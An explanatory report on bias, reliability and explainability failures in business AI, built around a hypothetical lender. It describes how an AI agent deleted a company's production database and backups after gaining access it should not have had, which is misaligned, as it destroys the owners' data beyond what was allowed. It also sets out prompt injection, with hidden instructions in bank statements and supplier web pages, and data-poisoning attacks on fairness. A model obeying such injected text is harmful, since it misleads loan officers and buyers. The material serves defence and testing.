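# Explainability, reliability and bias failures in business AI systems under attack

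## What bias, reliability and explainability failures are, and how attacks cause them

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score credit applications, screen job candidates, recommend suppliers and answer customers. Many of these systems are predictive models, which learn from past examples how inputs, such as an applicant's income, relate to an outcome, such as loan repayment. Others are large language models, which produce text and can also read documents, search databases and operate other software. Both kinds can fail while appearing to run normally. A bias failure occurs when a system treats one group of people worse than another. A reliability failure occurs when its answers are wrong, erratic or late. An explainability failure occurs when the explanation given for a decision bears little relation to how the system reached it.

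Old data, a careless choice of inputs or a change in the local economy can cause these failures without anyone intending them. A person who can alter the training data, the model or the documents it uses can also cause them deliberately. A security-adjacent failure is bias, unreliability or a misleading explanation that can arise by accident but that an attacker can also cause, worsen or exploit.

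### Measuring bias at one lender

A hypothetical consumer lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. B is a protected group, meaning its members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. A model scores every application, and the lender approves those above a cut-off. In an ordinary month it approves 60% of group A (4,800 people) and 54% of group B (1,080 people).

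The statistical parity difference is A's approval rate minus B's, here 6 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is B's rate divided by A's, here 0.90. If the lender approved both groups at the same rate, the difference would be 0 and the ratio 1.

The four-fifths rule comes from US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.80 can serve as initial evidence of discrimination. It has no validity outside that setting. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, describes a frequent misuse of the rule, in which practitioners treat any ratio above 0.80 as a pass. The lender's 0.90 therefore does not show that its lending is lawful or fair.

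Neither figure takes account of whether the decisions were right. As Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out, a company could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another and still accept equal shares of both. This can happen without any ill will, when the training data contain few people from one of the groups. Their alternative, equalised odds, asks for equal approval rates among people who would repay and, separately, equal approval rates among people who would default. In the standard vocabulary, the approval rate among good borrowers is the true positive rate and the approval rate among bad ones is the false positive rate. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps between groups. For the lender's ordinary month, the right and wrong decisions might look like this:

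| | Would repay, approved (right) | Would repay, declined (wrong) | Would default, approved (wrong) | Would default, declined (right) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,200 | 800 | 600 | 2,400 | 84% | 20% |
| Group B | 900 | 300 | 180 | 620 | 75% | 22.5% |

The gap in true positive rates is 9 points and the gap in false positive rates is 2.5, so the equalised odds difference is 9 points, which is worse than the 6-point approval gap suggested. The model is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B. It rejects 25% of B's good borrowers, compared with 16% of A's, and approves a slightly larger share of B's bad ones, which raises B's overall approval rate.

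That 9 may be unreliable for two reasons. The lender never observes whether the people it declined would have repaid, so it has to estimate half the table, for instance from the applicants' later records with other lenders. The measure also depends on accurate records of outcomes. Fairlearn warns that recorded labels may hold little value where past bias has shaped the data, and the same is true of falsified records. A person who can rewrite the repayment history changes both what the model learns and the data the lender uses to check it.

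### What reliability covers

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call a system reliable if people can depend on it to do its job for a given length of time, under the conditions its operator has specified. A good average test score does not establish that a system is reliable in this sense. For the lender, reliability consists of accuracy, calibration, consistency and availability.

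Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. In the table, 8,120 of 10,000 decisions are right, so overall accuracy is 81.2%. It is 82.5% for group A and 76% for group B. Because four-fifths of the applicants are in group A, accuracy for group B could fall badly while the overall figure barely changed.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model gives 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, about 800 of them should repay. The usual measure of calibration error sorts predictions into bands by confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. If only 700 of those 1,000 applicants repay, the gap in their band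 is 10 percentage points. Calibration can worsen without reducing accuracy, because an applicant scored at 80% whose true chance is 70% may be above the approval cut-off at both figures. But a lender that sets interest rates from the stated probability will still lose money. Good calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised odds.

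Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case. A fixed scoring formula does this automatically, but a language model may answer differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running a task repeatedly, taking the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and computing (2*p* − 1)². Ten successes in ten runs give 1, nine give 0.64 and five give 0. Ten failures in ten runs also give 1, which keeps the measure separate from accuracy. This is useful because people can plan around a system that always fails at the same task. When the researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, they found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, and that consistency was among the weak points.

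Availability means the answer arrives when someone needs it. A credit decision that takes four days because the system has stalled is an availability failure, even if it is correct.

Pan and colleagues add that declining to answer, or passing a case to a person, counts as reliable behaviour when the system lacks the basis for a conclusion. They also note that reliability test results may no longer hold once the lender changes the model, its instructions or its data sources.

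### Two kinds of explanation

When the lender declines someone, that person will want to know why, and a regulator may too. The common technical answer is feature attribution, which explains a model's output by showing how much each input contributed to it. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods.

A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the lender's score is 0.5 × income + 0.3 × area, where "area" is a rating of the applicant's neighbourhood. An applicant is 2 units below average on income and 1 unit below on area. For a linear score like this one, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, gives each input's contribution as its weight multiplied by the distance between the applicant's value and the average:

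- income: 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0
- area: 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3

The applicant scores 1.3 below the average applicant, and the two contributions add up to exactly that. Low income explains about three-quarters of the shortfall.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but income and neighbourhood are not. When two inputs are correlated, different methods can, with some justification, attribute different amounts to each. The result also depends on the population used to calculate the average. If the lender switched to a comparison group whose average income was one unit lower, the income contribution would shrink from −1.0 to −0.5, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed. A correct attribution can also conceal bias. Hardt and colleagues note that deleting a protected characteristic from the inputs is not an effective safeguard, because a model can reconstruct it from other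 inputs. If group B lives mostly in low-rated neighbourhoods, the −0.3 for area is partly a penalty for belonging to B, but the attribution does not show this.

More complicated models have no such short formula, so SHAP estimates an input's average effect across many combinations of the other inputs. LIME instead fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to a single applicant's. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output.

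Feature attribution is a calculation about a model's inputs and outputs. A language model's written reasons often look more convincing, but they are only more output from the model. Suppose the lender also runs an assistant, built on a language model, that reads applicants' uploaded payslips and bank statements, summarises them for loan officers and drafts refusal letters. If an officer asks why it described an applicant's income as unstable, the assistant will produce a fluent paragraph by the same process that produced the summary. Pan and colleagues contrast this with older expert systems, whose rules an engineer could inspect, and warn that a language model's written reasoning can be unfaithful to the process behind the conclusion even when the conclusion is correct. They count a right answer with invalid reasoning as a failure. That seems the right standard for a lender that has to give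 people true reasons for refusing them.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by when they happen and what the attacker controls. Three types matter most for business systems.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The lender retrains its model each quarter on a table of past loans. An employee, a data supplier or an intruder who can write to that table could mark good borrowers from group B as defaulters. Poisoning can degrade the whole model or change its results only for chosen cases. A backdoor, which is harder to find, leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker planted. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) designed poisoned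 records to make models less fair, and these widened the gaps between groups in most of their experiments.

Evasion means altering an input so that a finished model produces a wrong output, without changing the training data or the model. A loan broker might discover that certain job titles or ways of splitting up debts lift applications over the cut-off, and rewrite clients' forms accordingly. Each altered form affects one decision. But if the broker's clients come mainly from group A, the altered forms together raise A's approval rate and widen the gap between it and group B's, even if nobody intended to harm group B.

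Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker may be the person typing to the model. In the indirect form, the text sits in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else, and the victim is often the model's own user. In the lender's case, a line hidden in an uploaded bank statement could instruct the assistant to leave missed payments out of its summary. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have used injected text to make systems give false summaries, suppress sources of information and, in an attack on availability, slow themselves down with time-consuming tasks.

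Attackers can also target explanations. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of research up to March 2024, describes attacks that change an explanation without changing the decision. An insider could use one to make a score that depends on neighbourhood appear to depend on income. The survey also covers attackers who study genuine explanations to learn which inputs are worth altering. A lender that publishes detailed attributions therefore helps dishonest brokers as well as applicants.

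### One widening gap, three causes

Suppose that three months later the lender still approves 60% of group A, but its approvals in group B have fallen from 1,080 people to 960, or 48% of the group. The statistical parity difference has doubled to 12 percentage points, and the disparate impact ratio has fallen to 0.80. Very different events could have produced these figures.

The cause may be old data. At the last retraining, an engineer may have added ten years of archived decisions to the training set, using the loan officers' verdicts in place of repayment records. Those officers turned down group B more readily, and the model learned to do the same. *Bita* (2025), a paper on a software assistant for fairness testing, lists historical or unbalanced data among the usual sources of bias, along with poorly chosen inputs and unintended correlations between protected characteristics and other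 variables.

The cause can also be drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. Say the lender approves 72% of applications for car loans and 42% of those for unsecured loans, and these rates are the same for both groups. If 60% of A's applicants and 40% of B's want car loans, the overall approval rates are 60% and 54%. Now a car dealer in B's part of town closes, and the share of B's applicants who want car loans falls to 20%. B's approval rate drops to 48%, although the model has not changed and still approves both groups at the same rate for each product. Something similar happened in graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, a case Fairlearn describes. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, yet only four of 85 departments showed bias against women and six showed bias against men, because women had tended to apply to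 the more competitive departments.

Or somebody tampered with the loan table before the retraining and inserted false defaults for group B.

The approval figures are the same in each case, and more fairness statistics of the same kind may not help. Hardt and colleagues proved that any test using only group, decision and true outcome will fail to separate some situations that have different underlying causes and that people would judge differently. They were not writing about attackers, but the same reasoning applies, since every measure computed from matching counts will also match. The lender needs other information to separate the causes. A breakdown by product would expose the car dealer, but it would probably not distinguish the archive from the tampering, since both enter through the same retraining and both lead the model to score group B lower. To tell those two apart, the lender needs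 provenance, the record of where data, a model or a document came from and who changed it.

### Whether to treat these failures as security problems

Bias and tampering can have the same cause. If anyone can edit a training table without review, either a careless engineer or a saboteur can corrupt it. The change log, the model's version history and stored copies of inputs are also useful evidence in both discrimination and intrusion inquiries. A company that keeps these records for only one purpose may find that the other team cannot use them. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) similarly argues that security weaknesses can lead to bias rather than remaining isolated technical faults.

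Detection is another reason for joint work. Chan and Tong observe that an attack on fairness may go unnoticed if nobody monitors outcomes for the group it targets. A security team that watches only for stolen data and falling accuracy could miss it, although their heaviest attacks reduced accuracy enough for an alert team to notice. The specialist literature does not make joint work easy. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy and other flaws that arise without an adversary, while Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but a company that bases its checks on only one of the two will miss the problems that one excludes.

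Most bias, however, does not come from an attack. The sources of bias that *Bita* lists all arise in ordinary model building, and Chan and Tong ran their attack on benchmark datasets, not against a working lender. If the lender's staff begin by looking for an intruder, there will usually be none to find, and group B will keep receiving fewer loans while they search.

Treating AI failures as security problems can also draw attention away from ordinary discrimination. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing, since "safety" covers harms in general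 while "security" often implies an adversary. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government appeared to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Kyle did say that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, which suggests that the government divided responsibility for bias rather than abandoning it. Such a division is still risky inside a company, because a security team that takes charge of the question and finds no intruder has little reason to keep investigating, even if the system still discriminates.

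On balance, the objections are reasons not to replace fairness work with security work, but they do little to weaken the case for doing both. Tampering is worth considering as a possible cause whenever a gap widens, though it will rarely be the most likely one. The lender's security staff can check who edited the loan table while its fairness reviewers examine the 120 approvals that group B has lost.

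## Listing the systems at risk, the likely attackers and their routes

The lender's security staff can check who edited the loan table only if somebody has recorded that the table feeds the credit model and which accounts can change it. Many companies may lack such a record. BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) reports that 28% of business leaders know what data sources their company uses to train or deploy its AI tools. BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification and training. Its *Trust in AI* (2025) describes the polling, which covered more than 850 leaders in eight countries. The figure shows that the people responsible for these systems often do not know what data feeds them, but their companies may still have a list, since a chief executive may reasonably leave such details to somebody else.

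### The inventory

The first task is an inventory with one entry for each AI system. Suppose the lender also has a purchasing assistant, built on a language model, that reads web pages and recommends suppliers of office equipment. The entries for it and for the credit model might look like this:

| | Credit model | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approves or declines 10,000 loan applications a month | Recommends a supplier for about 40 purchases a month; a buyer places the order |
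| People affected | Applicants, including those in group B | The lender's buyers and the firms competing for orders |
| Data sources | The loan table, credit bureau files, application forms | Product pages, review sites, past orders, notes saved from earlier searches |
| Supplier | The lender's own team; a bureau supplies the credit files | A software firm that rents its language model from another company |
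| Explanations | Feature attributions for loan officers; reasons in refusal letters | A written paragraph in favour of the recommended supplier |
| Who can write to what it reads | Eight staff, the retraining software and the bureau; applicants and brokers, through their own forms | Anyone who can publish a web page; the buyers |

The last row takes the most work because it has to include software accounts as well as people. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent gained access through a credential error and an access token that nobody had checked. A list of employees with permission to edit the database would not have included the agent.

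The supplier row should cover what each supplier's product is built on, as well as the supplier's name. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that apparently independent AI providers often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions. If the lender's document assistant and its purchasing assistant come from different firms but run on the same language model, an injected instruction that works on one may well work on the other. Using one to check the other would then give less protection than it seems to. How much a supplier will disclose about these shared components depends largely on the contract.

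Third-party tools belong on the list of systems at risk. The consulting firm BCG (2023), working with MIT Sloan Management Review, surveyed 1,240 people at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million and traced 55% of AI-related failures to third-party tools. An inventory of in-house systems alone would have missed those failures. The figure does not show that third-party tools are worse than in-house ones, because 53% of the organisations used only third-party tools.

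### Five routes into a system

An attacker can reach a business AI system through its training data, its live inputs, the documents and memory it uses, its explanations, or its activity logs.

| Route | Who would gain | What fails | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A fraud ring that wants its members approved; an employee with a grudge; a data supplier hiding errors | Reliability, bias | Mostly experiments, although intruders have reached training data in the field |
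| Live inputs | An applicant, job-seeker or broker; a loan officer with a sales target | Reliability; also bias, if the cheating is more common in one group | The field for forged documents; mostly experiments for inputs tuned to one model |
| Retrieved documents and memory | A seller; a competitor | Reliability; fair treatment of rival suppliers | The field and experiments |
| Explanations | A supplier hiding a defect; a manager defending a model; a broker studying how it scores | Explainability | Mostly experiments |
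| Logs | An insider; a supplier whose fee depends on results; an intruder covering tracks | Detection of all three failures | The field for log tampering in general; mostly experiments for fairness figures |

**Training data.** Few people would profit directly from a lender that discriminates against group B. Unlike Chan and Tong in their experiments, a real attacker is more likely to widen the gap between groups as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A fraud ring might insert fake records of repaid loans that share a few unusual features with the applications its members are about to file. The model learns to associate those features with repayment. Reliability fails first, because the ring's loans default. If the same features are common among honest applicants in group A, that group's approval rate rises as well. A discrimination scandal may be the aim, however, for people who want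 to do damage for its own sake or for leverage, such as a dismissed employee or an extortionist.

In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, confirmed a breach that affected customers' datasets and unfinished models. Mills reports that the company traced the breach to internal credentials. An intruder who can read such files may also be able to poison them. However, Mills does not describe any altered data, and the evidence that poisoning causes unfair decisions still comes mainly from experiments.

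**Live inputs.** A lender has to accept application forms from strangers, so this route is always open. Each applicant controls only one form, but insiders can affect many. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that employees and agents can use general-purpose AI to produce credible fakes and obscure audit trails. It connects this with a British offence, in force since September 2025, that covers fraud meant to benefit the organisation or its clients. A search for saboteurs would miss people who commit this kind of fraud. For example, a loan officer who forges a payslip to meet a sales target is trying to help the lender, but the forgery still leads the model to approve a borrower who cannot repay.

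**Retrieved documents and memory.** Many systems built on language models search the web or a document store and add relevant passages to the model's input. Some also save notes from one session in a memory that the model reads in later sessions. The obvious attacker is a seller, and companies have already hidden promotional instructions in web content for assistants to read. An instruction saved in memory can keep influencing recommendations even after the seller takes the page down.

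The same result can occur without an attack. Mills points out that purchasing tools can disadvantage smaller firms that perform at least as well as larger ones, because the smaller firms leave fewer of the structured signals that a model treats as marks of authority. If a good local supplier never appears on the assistant's shortlist, a rival may be cheating, or the supplier's website may just contain too little information. Favouring one seller over another is usually a commercial problem rather than unlawful discrimination, but the affected firms have a fair complaint either way.

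**Explanations.** Suppose a software firm offers the lender a ready-made scoring model that relies heavily on neighbourhood. Accurate attributions might lose the firm the sale, so it has a motive to supply an explanation tool that hides this reliance. Pachl and colleagues survey attacks that show this is possible, though these are research demonstrations, not cases from the market. A seller needs no special technique to manipulate the purchasing assistant's explanations. The seller can use the same web page to win the recommendation and to supply wording for the paragraph that justifies it.

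**Logs.** Editing a log changes what the lender believes about past decisions, but not the decisions themselves. In the month when group B's approval rate fell to 48%, deleting 222 of the group's 1,040 refusals from the log would have brought the recorded rate back to 54%, and the monthly report would have shown nothing wrong.

### How often companies report failures and attacks

A company ranking its own systems would like to know how common these attacks are. Surveys from 2026 give figures from about 20% to 80%, and most of that spread seems to come from differences in their questions.

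Surveys that ask the broadest questions report the highest numbers. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats the main finding of a companion study, *The cost of AI failure*, that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year. BSI also polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets, but *Human by Design* does not present the 75% as a result of that poll. A "failure" could be a chatbot's wrong answer, a discriminatory refusal or a poisoned model. Mills reported the figure under a headline that added "breaches, and bias", words that do not appear in the statistic.

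In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of surveyed executives in Europe and the Middle East said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management. According to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in September 2026, asking about the previous year. Nordqvist notes that these are executives' own reports and not an independent audit. The answers also depend on how readily companies report problems to senior management, so a firm with good internal reporting could look worse than one where problems never leave the department.

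Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026), a press release from a Swedish maker of documentation software, reports that seven in ten survey respondents saw materially wrong AI answers or actions at least once a month. This figure measures reliability, and although injected instructions could have caused some of the errors, ordinary model mistakes are enough to explain a rate that high.

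Survey questions about security are closer to the subject, but they still combine things that a tester needs to separate. Hale (2026), in *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues*, reports that four in five companies had experienced an AI security "incident or vulnerability". That wording counts a company that found a weakness and fixed it before anyone noticed the same as one that lost its customers' data. Business Today's *AI governance gap* (2026) covers a survey of security chiefs by Sprinto, which sells compliance software. It found that nearly one in three organisations had suffered a major AI-related security incident. The affected organisations named threats such as data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, but also "shadow AI", meaning staff use of tools the company has not approved.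 An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot has caused a security incident without anyone attacking an AI system.

Only one of these surveys has a headline figure for manipulation alone. According to EconoTimes' *BCG Survey Flags Attacks on AI Systems as Defensive Programs Remain Limited* (2026), 21% of 1,000 senior leaders worldwide had encountered manipulation of an AI system, while 32% reported exposure of sensitive data through their own AI tools or data pipelines. The 21% is probably the best available estimate of what share of companies know they have had such an attack. It excludes undetected attacks and does not separate poisoned training data from hostile web pages.

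Another 21% figure measures something different. Mills writes that IBM's 2026 report on data breaches found that 21% of organisations had a breach involving an AI model or application. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) explains that the sample was 602 organisations, all of which had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The 21% therefore represents about 126 breached organisations and can't be used as a rate for companies in general. Mills adds that 92% of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. How much that matters depends on how many of the other organisations lacked them too.

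None of these headline figures measures bias separately. Their sponsors also tend to sell something that would help with the problem. BSI sells certification, IBM and Sprinto sell software, and BCG sells advice. The figures still support the modest conclusion that AI failures are common and that a minority of companies have noticed an attack on an AI system, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack on a particular model.

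Poor record-keeping adds to the uncertainty. The trade news site SecurityBrief UK reported from BSI's 2025 study that 32% of businesses had a process for recording AI problems or inaccuracies and 29% had one for managing AI incidents. *Human by Design* reports that 38% had an AI governance programme in 2026. A compilation of survey results that BSI (2026) published in July shows that 30% had processes to assess AI risks and 35% formally assessed how AI systems perform. Mills cites a 2026 BSI figure of 47% for formal incident processes, which would be a steep rise from 29%. This may be a mix-up, since BSI's 2025 study found that 47% had formal processes to control the use of AI.

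Even companies with a documented process may not be able to act on it quickly. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, risk and security staff, asked people in those professions in Europe how fast their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. 59% did not know, and 21% said within half an hour. In the IBM survey, only 40% of the organisations where an incident had reached senior leadership said they had changed their AI governance in response.

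### Ranking the two systems

The lender therefore has to rank its systems using its own facts, most of which are in the inventory. The ranking depends on how many people have access to each system, how strong their motive to attack it is, how much harm an attack would do, and how easily the lender would detect it.

Anyone with a website can publish text that the purchasing assistant reads. The most dangerous route to the credit model is the loan table, which only eight employees, one program and the bureau can change. Brokers and applicants can also reach the model, but only one form at a time.

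Sellers also have the steadier motive, because a hidden line of text costs them almost nothing, could bring repeat orders and is unlikely to be punished. A fraud ring stands to gain more from each successful loan but needs an insider or a break-in to poison the table.

A poisoned loan table can do more harm, however, than a hostile page that steers purchases. If the average purchase costs $5,000 and the page steers 10 of the month's 40 orders to a firm that overcharges by 15%, the lender loses $7,500. A poisoned loan table could deprive group B of 120 approvals a month, and those applicants may lose a car or a flat as a result.

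A buyer can check an assistant's supplier recommendation the same afternoon by comparing the price with two others, although the text that influenced the assistant may be invisible on the page. Poisoned loan records are much harder to detect because they produce the same approval figures as biased old data, and repayment results take months or years to come in.

Many companies would turn this into a score. If the lender marks each factor from 1 to 3, with 3 the most worrying, the credit model might get 1 for access, 2 for motive, 3 for harm and 3 for difficulty of detection. The purchasing assistant might get 3, 3, 1 and 2. The two systems tie whether the lender adds the marks (9) or multiplies them (18), yet they need different attention. The assistant faces frequent, easy attacks with modest losses, so the lender should first make sure that a buyer really looks at each recommendation before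 ordering. The credit model faces a rarer attack with serious consequences, so it first needs a reliable history of every change to the loan table.

If the lender has the staff to examine only one system properly this quarter, it should examine the credit model. A poisoned model harms applicants who are wrongly refused and usually have no way of finding out, whereas the lender itself bears most of the cost of a bad purchase and can change supplier next month. A single product update could change this priority. If the software firm lets the purchasing assistant place and pay for orders itself, the buyer will no longer check them, and an attacker could use a web page to spend the lender's money before anyone has compared prices.

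## Testing for bias introduced through training data

The lender has decided to examine its credit model first, starting with the loan table. Serious harm to group B may barely change overall accuracy, the obvious check after each retraining, because group B supplies only a fifth of applicants. Suppose the lender has improved the model since the ordinary month in the earlier table, so that it now gets 15% of decisions wrong in both groups. Someone then poisons the loan table, and after the next retraining the error rate is still 15% in group A but 25% in group B. Wrong decisions about group B increase from 300 a month to 500, while accuracy across all 10,000 applications falls only from 85% to 83%.

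The fall in overall accuracy equals the rise in group B's error rate multiplied by the group's share of applicants, which here is 10 points × 0.2, or 2 points. If group B made up 5% of applicants, the same rise would lower overall accuracy by half a point, a drop few companies would investigate.

Group B can also lose loans without any change in its accuracy. Suppose the poisoned model refuses another 100 applicants from B who would have repaid and another 100 who would have defaulted. The extra mistakes and the extra correct refusals cancel out, so accuracy stays the same for B and overall, but B's approval rate falls by 10 points. The lender therefore needs to measure approval rates and true positive rates for each group as well as error rates.

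### How a few false records move the boundary

A model's decision boundary separates the applicants it approves from those it declines. Training puts the boundary where it best fits the past records as a whole. False records affect the boundary much more where genuine records are scarce, and a minority group usually has fewer records.

A very simple lending model might approve an applicant if at least 70% of similar past borrowers in the same neighbourhood repaid. Suppose the loan table holds 1,000 past borrowers with a certain income and level of debt in a mostly group A neighbourhood, of whom 800 repaid, and 100 with the same finances in a mostly group B neighbourhood, of whom 75 repaid. At 80% and 75%, both neighbourhoods pass. Adding ten false defaults to the first neighbourhood's records would lower its rate to 79% (800 of 1,010) without changing any decisions. If they were added to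 the second instead, its rate would fall to 68% (75 of 110), and the model would decline everyone there with those finances, even though it has no input for group membership. The ten false records would make up less than 1% of this part of the table. Total accuracy would barely change because applicants with much stronger or weaker finances would get the same decisions as before.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) measured how much poisoned training data can reduce a model's accuracy for one group without reducing it much for others. They used Adult, a standard research dataset of census records, to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In one test, about 48 poisoned records, by the paper's count, cut accuracy by 66.7 percentage points in one small cluster of similar people. At a lower rate of poisoning,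 attacks on the five worst-hit clusters reduced accuracy for everyone else by an average of 1.4 points.

An algorithm had picked out those clusters, which did not necessarily match any protected group. When the researchers chose targets by education, race and sex, the damage was smaller but still considerable. Accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. A lender that compared only women with men, or only Black applicants with white ones, could miss such a drop. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also used the Adult dataset and found that subgroups differ widely in how easily an attacker can harm them, so a good result for one subgroup is weak evidence about another.

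### What the experiments on fairness attacks found

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo introduced the idea of poisoning data specifically to make a model unfair. They tested it on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset of offenders in Broward County, Florida, that records whether police rearrested each person within two years. In their simplest illustration, the poisoned records slightly tilted the model's decision boundary, so the model rejected more of the disadvantaged group and accepted more of the advantaged one. Accuracy fell only moderately. An attack designed just to cause errors had much less effect on fairness, which suggests that a defence built to catch that sort of attack may miss one aimed at fairness.

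Solans and colleagues' attack did not need access to the real model, because poisoned data tuned on a substitute trained on similar data still worked on the real one. Above about 20% poisoned data, however, the attack using a substitute became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough for a defender to notice. Poisoned data tuned for one kind of model was also less effective against decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, than against models that separate the data with a single line.

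Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, made poisoned training data harder to spot by using only records that an anomaly detector would accept. One of their two methods, anchoring, plants false records that closely resemble those of genuine members of the same group. They considered it the subtler method and suited to someone who wants to profit from biased decisions without attracting attention.

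Chan and Tong later compared anchoring with a new method across a wider range of models. Their three datasets were German Credit, which classifies people as good or bad credit risks (800 records), a survey of drug use (1,500) and COMPAS (5,771), with sex as the protected characteristic in each. They attacked four types of model on every dataset:

- naive Bayes, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence about the outcome
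- logistic regression, which scores people with a weighted sum of the inputs
- decision trees
- nearest neighbours, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases.

Chan and Tong measured accuracy, the statistical parity difference and the equalised odds difference. They raised the poisoning budget, which is the number of poisoned records as a share of the clean ones, to as much as 100%, where half the enlarged training set is false. The new method uses a substitute model to decide which group's records to falsify next, then chooses among 100 candidate sets of poisoned records by weighing added unfairness against lost accuracy. For anchoring, they ran one version that chose the candidate with the best accuracy and another that chose the most unfair candidate.

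The table shows some of their results at the full budget. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the equalised odds difference, both in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | New method | Anchoring, best accuracy | Anchoring, most unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | −23.5 / +82.8 | +2.5 / −1.8 | −6.5 / +37.0 |
| Drug use, logistic regression | −24.4 / +83.4 | −5.7 / +25.1 | −14.5 / +43.9 |
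| COMPAS, logistic regression | −28.1 / +77.0 | −0.3 / +33.6 | −13.4 / +66.5 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −30.6 / +77.5 | −1.3 / −5.0 | −1.7 / −3.6 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours | −4.4 / +15.9 | −5.3 / +3.4 | −5.5 / +5.3 |

These figures give little support to Chan and Tong's claim that their new method is stealthy. It cut accuracy by at least 18.5 points in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, and by 41.9 points in the worst case. The exception was nearest neighbours on COMPAS, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

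The result that should worry a defender most comes from an older method, anchoring. On COMPAS with logistic regression, it widened the equalised odds difference by 33.6 points while lowering accuracy by 0.3 points, a change that no accuracy check would catch. On German Credit, it widened the difference by 37 points and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Anchoring was much less effective against decision trees and nearest neighbours, and the new method's main advance is that it works on those too.

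Extreme unfairness is hard to hide because it makes a model inaccurate. The new method pushed the equalised odds difference to its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve settings. In Chan and Tong's data, a model that accepted everyone of one sex and rejected everyone of the other would be right for only 51% to 62% of people, depending on the dataset. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to settle for a moderate gap, so a tester should worry more about a gap of 5 or 10 points than one of 80.

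Anyone who counted the rows would also notice that a loan table had doubled in size between quarters, so smaller budgets matter more in practice. Chan and Tong present these results in charts, without a table of figures. They report that the new method generally harmed fairness more than anchoring did at most budgets, and that it also caused more errors on naive Bayes and logistic regression.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) tested amounts of poisoned data that an intruder might manage to insert. With poison equal to 10% of the clean records, about 211 records, their most effective attack on COMPAS widened the statistical parity difference between Black and white defendants from 17.5 to 24.6 points, even though the model was trained with a limit on unfairness. Accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 88.3%. The researchers had kept only the easier cases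 for their clean training and test data, so results might differ on real loan data, which has more borderline applicants.

A small poisoning budget does not always increase bias much. In another test, Van and colleagues aimed the attack mostly at accuracy and set the budget at 2.5%. Accuracy fell from about 95% to between 87% and 89%, but the equalised odds difference rose only from 8.6 points without poison to at most 8.9. With a 15% budget, the difference reached 10.7 to 14.2 points.

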